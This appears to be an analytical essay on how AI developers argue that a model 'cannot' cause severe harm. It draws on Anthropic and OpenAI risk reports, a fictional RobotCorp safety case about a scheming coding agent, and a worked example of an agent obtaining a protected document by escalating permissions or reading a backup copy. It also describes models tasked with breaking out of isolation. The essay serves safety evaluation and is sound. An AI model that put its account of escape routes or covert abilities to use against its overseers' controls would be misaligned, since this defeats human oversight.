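Anthropic supported the claim about Sonnet 5 only by comparing it with another model, at least in its summary. A comparison takes little work, but any mistake in the judgement about the other model carries over. It also relies on the ordering assumption behind easiest-first testing, because a model that does worse on every test could still be better at something that no test measures. The claim about Opus 5.5 depends partly on Mythos 5.1 in the same way, so the evidence about Mythos 5.1 supports the claims about both models.

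That evidence is thin in places. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outside reviewers, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but notes that this judgement relies mostly on experts' opinions of the model's work. There may have been fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In an automated RNA sequence modelling and design task, the model had a budget of one million tokens, worth $50 at the public price. The reviewers estimate that the human participants had 2 to 10 times as many resources, and they want Anthropic to raise the budget or show how the score changes with it. They also criticise Anthropic for not asking outsiders to check the CB-2 finding.

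Anthropic's own confidence has fallen. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* called the CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic was still unsure about Mythos 5.1 and kept biological safeguards on the version it released to the public, so the decision didn't depend on the inability claim alone.

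Anthropic updated its thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research in August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). A statement that a model is "below the threshold" may therefore refer to different abilities in July and in September. The report's argument about misaligned models includes eight claims, one of which is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Others concern the models' tendencies and the measures that would limit harm. The report lists as a limitation the possibility that covert abilities are stronger than Anthropic believes.

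Infobae reports a similar mixture at OpenAI, which rates GPT-Rosalind-6 High in biology but not Critical. After adjustment for refusals, the model exceeded the High mark on three of four tests. OpenAI cautions that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully assess the ability to cause biological harm, and it gives the model only to organisations it has approved.

### A case for dropping the inability argument

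Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, describe how a team tried to reuse an inability argument. Over 12 weeks, team members played the safety staff and the decision-maker at RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work beside people. The company wanted to use a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5, so the team started from Google DeepMind's published argument that this model could not cause severe harm by scheming.

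The argument did not fit RobotCorp's situation because DeepMind had written it for use inside Google and assumed Google's oversight of the model. The external reviewers had also taken severe harm to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp could accept no more than $10 million. Because the argument relied on oversight, Barrett and colleagues suggest that it was really a control argument. The team built new controls into its safety case and kept the inability argument as an extra source of confidence. Of the 18 defeaters it listed for the case, 11 concerned the inability argument. The team concluded that there were strong reasons to remove that argument and plans to do so in a future version.

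They expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable systems, and cite the Hugging Face incident. This is reasonable for scheming, which depends on broad abilities, some of which agents have already shown. But the same conclusion doesn't follow for every harm. For example, a break-in to a computer network provides little evidence about whether a model can replace a rare expert in weapons design.

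Removing the inability branch also makes the argument depend entirely on the controls. RobotCorp had not gathered evidence that its controls would work, and one of them had no standard precedent to judge it against. The team changed its decision and invested in more controls and evidence instead of deploying the agent. Barrett and colleagues still think that an inability case with no assumptions about oversight would be very useful to companies that build on somebody else's model, because they get the model without the developer's controls.

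### The parts of a claim

A claim of inability is easier to check, and to withdraw when it becomes false, if the developer writes down six things.

1. The actor, tools and setting. A claim about an amateur with a laptop doesn't cover a state, and a claim about a model working alone doesn't cover a hundred copies working together. Small differences matter. OpenAI corrected an outside score for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%, Infobae reports, because the model had had web search and the models in the comparison had not.
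2. The routes considered. The list should include routes that the evaluators ruled out, with the reason, so that a reader who knows of another one can see that it is missing. It should also name who drew the map.
3. The failed cut set. The developer should name the steps whose failure blocks every listed route, and give the number of serious attempts at each one and the highest success rate consistent with the failures.
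4. Why the steps are unavoidable. For a single step, this is an argument that no route avoids it. For several, it is an argument that every route needs at least one of them. The developer should distinguish a reason that comes from how the target works from a record of what attackers have done so far.
5. Known defeaters. RobotCorp's list is a useful model. For each defeater the team recorded which claim it threatens, whether anyone has dealt with it, and how serious it would be.
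6. An expiry date, and the events that would reopen the question earlier. RobotCorp's claim covers three months, and a new version of the model loses its permission to add code until somebody validates it again. Other events are the release of better tools, the theft of the weights, a change in the threshold, or one success by a route that isn't on the list.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers publish similar conditions of use for customers, as suppliers of components for railways and cars already do.

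The fourth part takes the most work and is the easiest to leave out. A developer can fill in the other parts from its own records, but the fourth requires knowledge of the target, which may belong to someone else.

### From "cannot" to a supported claim

Suppose an agent in the document example passes the tests of A, C and D but fails B on every attempt, and the failures are real. The developer writes, "The agent cannot obtain the protected document." The results support only a claim about the planned route, because nobody has tested whether the agent can read the unprotected backup copy (E).

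To support a stronger claim, the evaluators need a cut set. They know that the network holds only two copies of the document, one on the file server and one on the backup machine. Opening the file server takes higher permissions, so any agent that reads the document must either gain those permissions or read the backup. The evaluators define B broadly, so that finding an administrator's login counts as a success, and they start the test of E with an ordinary account.

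Suppose the agent fails all 300 attempts at each of the two tests, after good elicitation. To be 95% confident in the upper limits on both success rates together, we can set each limit at 97.5% confidence, which gives about 1.2% per step. The agent must succeed at at least one of the two steps to get the document, so its chance of getting it in one attempt is at most the sum of the limits, about 2.4%. This assumes that the agent does no better when it has to find the first account itself. With only 60 attempts at each test, all failed, the limit would be about 12%.

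The supported claim then takes a paragraph:

> Working alone, with the listed tools and no safeguards, this agent obtains the document from a network like the test network in fewer than about 1 attempt in 40. Every route the evaluators know of needs either permission to open the file server or access to the backup copy, because the network holds no other copies. After training on demonstrations of both, the agent achieved neither in 300 serious attempts at each. The evaluators did not test networks with staff whom an agent could deceive, groups of agents, or help from a person. The claim expires after three months, or sooner if the agent gets new tools or training, somebody obtains the document another way, or networks of this kind turn out to hold more copies.

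The revised claim rightly drops the word "cannot", because at a success rate of 2.4%, an attacker with 20 independent attempts would get the document nearly 40% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but the developer would need more runs, or a setting that limits the number of attempts, to claim that.

A reader can also see which decisions the claim supports. It might justify letting the agent work unattended in a similar isolated network, but not releasing the model to the public. A user could supply the missing step, and a real company keeps copies of its documents in email, on laptops and on paper. To make the claim about real companies, a developer has to find out where they keep their copies.

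### When no failed step is unavoidable

Evaluators may not find a cut set, perhaps because the agent has passed a test on one of the routes or because there are too many routes to list. In that case, the Forum advises putting precautionary safeguards in place or running a threat simulation.

If the agent repeatedly fails a test of the whole task under realistic conditions, the developer can claim a low success rate in that setting, though the claim should still specify the actor, the tools and when it expires. Developers have started running tests of this kind in biology. Turner quotes a description of an exploratory test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to complete as much of a simulated laboratory workflow as it could by itself, modifying the DNA of three harmless organisms and then designing a way to check the results. Simulated laboratory work omits physical handling, so a success would leave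 part of the real task untested.

If the agent succeeds at the whole task, the inability claim is false however it is worded, and the case has to rest on safeguards. OpenAI describes this approach in a November 2026 post. The company trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors all internal use that involves tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the isolation.

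Safeguards need testing as much as abilities do, and they can change when abilities don't. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reports no distinct step change in the model's biological abilities. But an early version, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. A claim based on safeguards should therefore name the exact version tested and the safeguards that were switched on.

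The map of routes is still useful for deciding where safeguards should go. Suppose the company with the protected document installs an alarm that locks any account whose permissions change unexpectedly. The alarm stops an agent that raises its own permissions, but not one that reads the backup copy. A second safeguard on the backup machine would close that route. Alternatively, the company could require a physical key for every login. Both routes need an account, so this one measure would block both, even for an agent that is very good at finding passwords.
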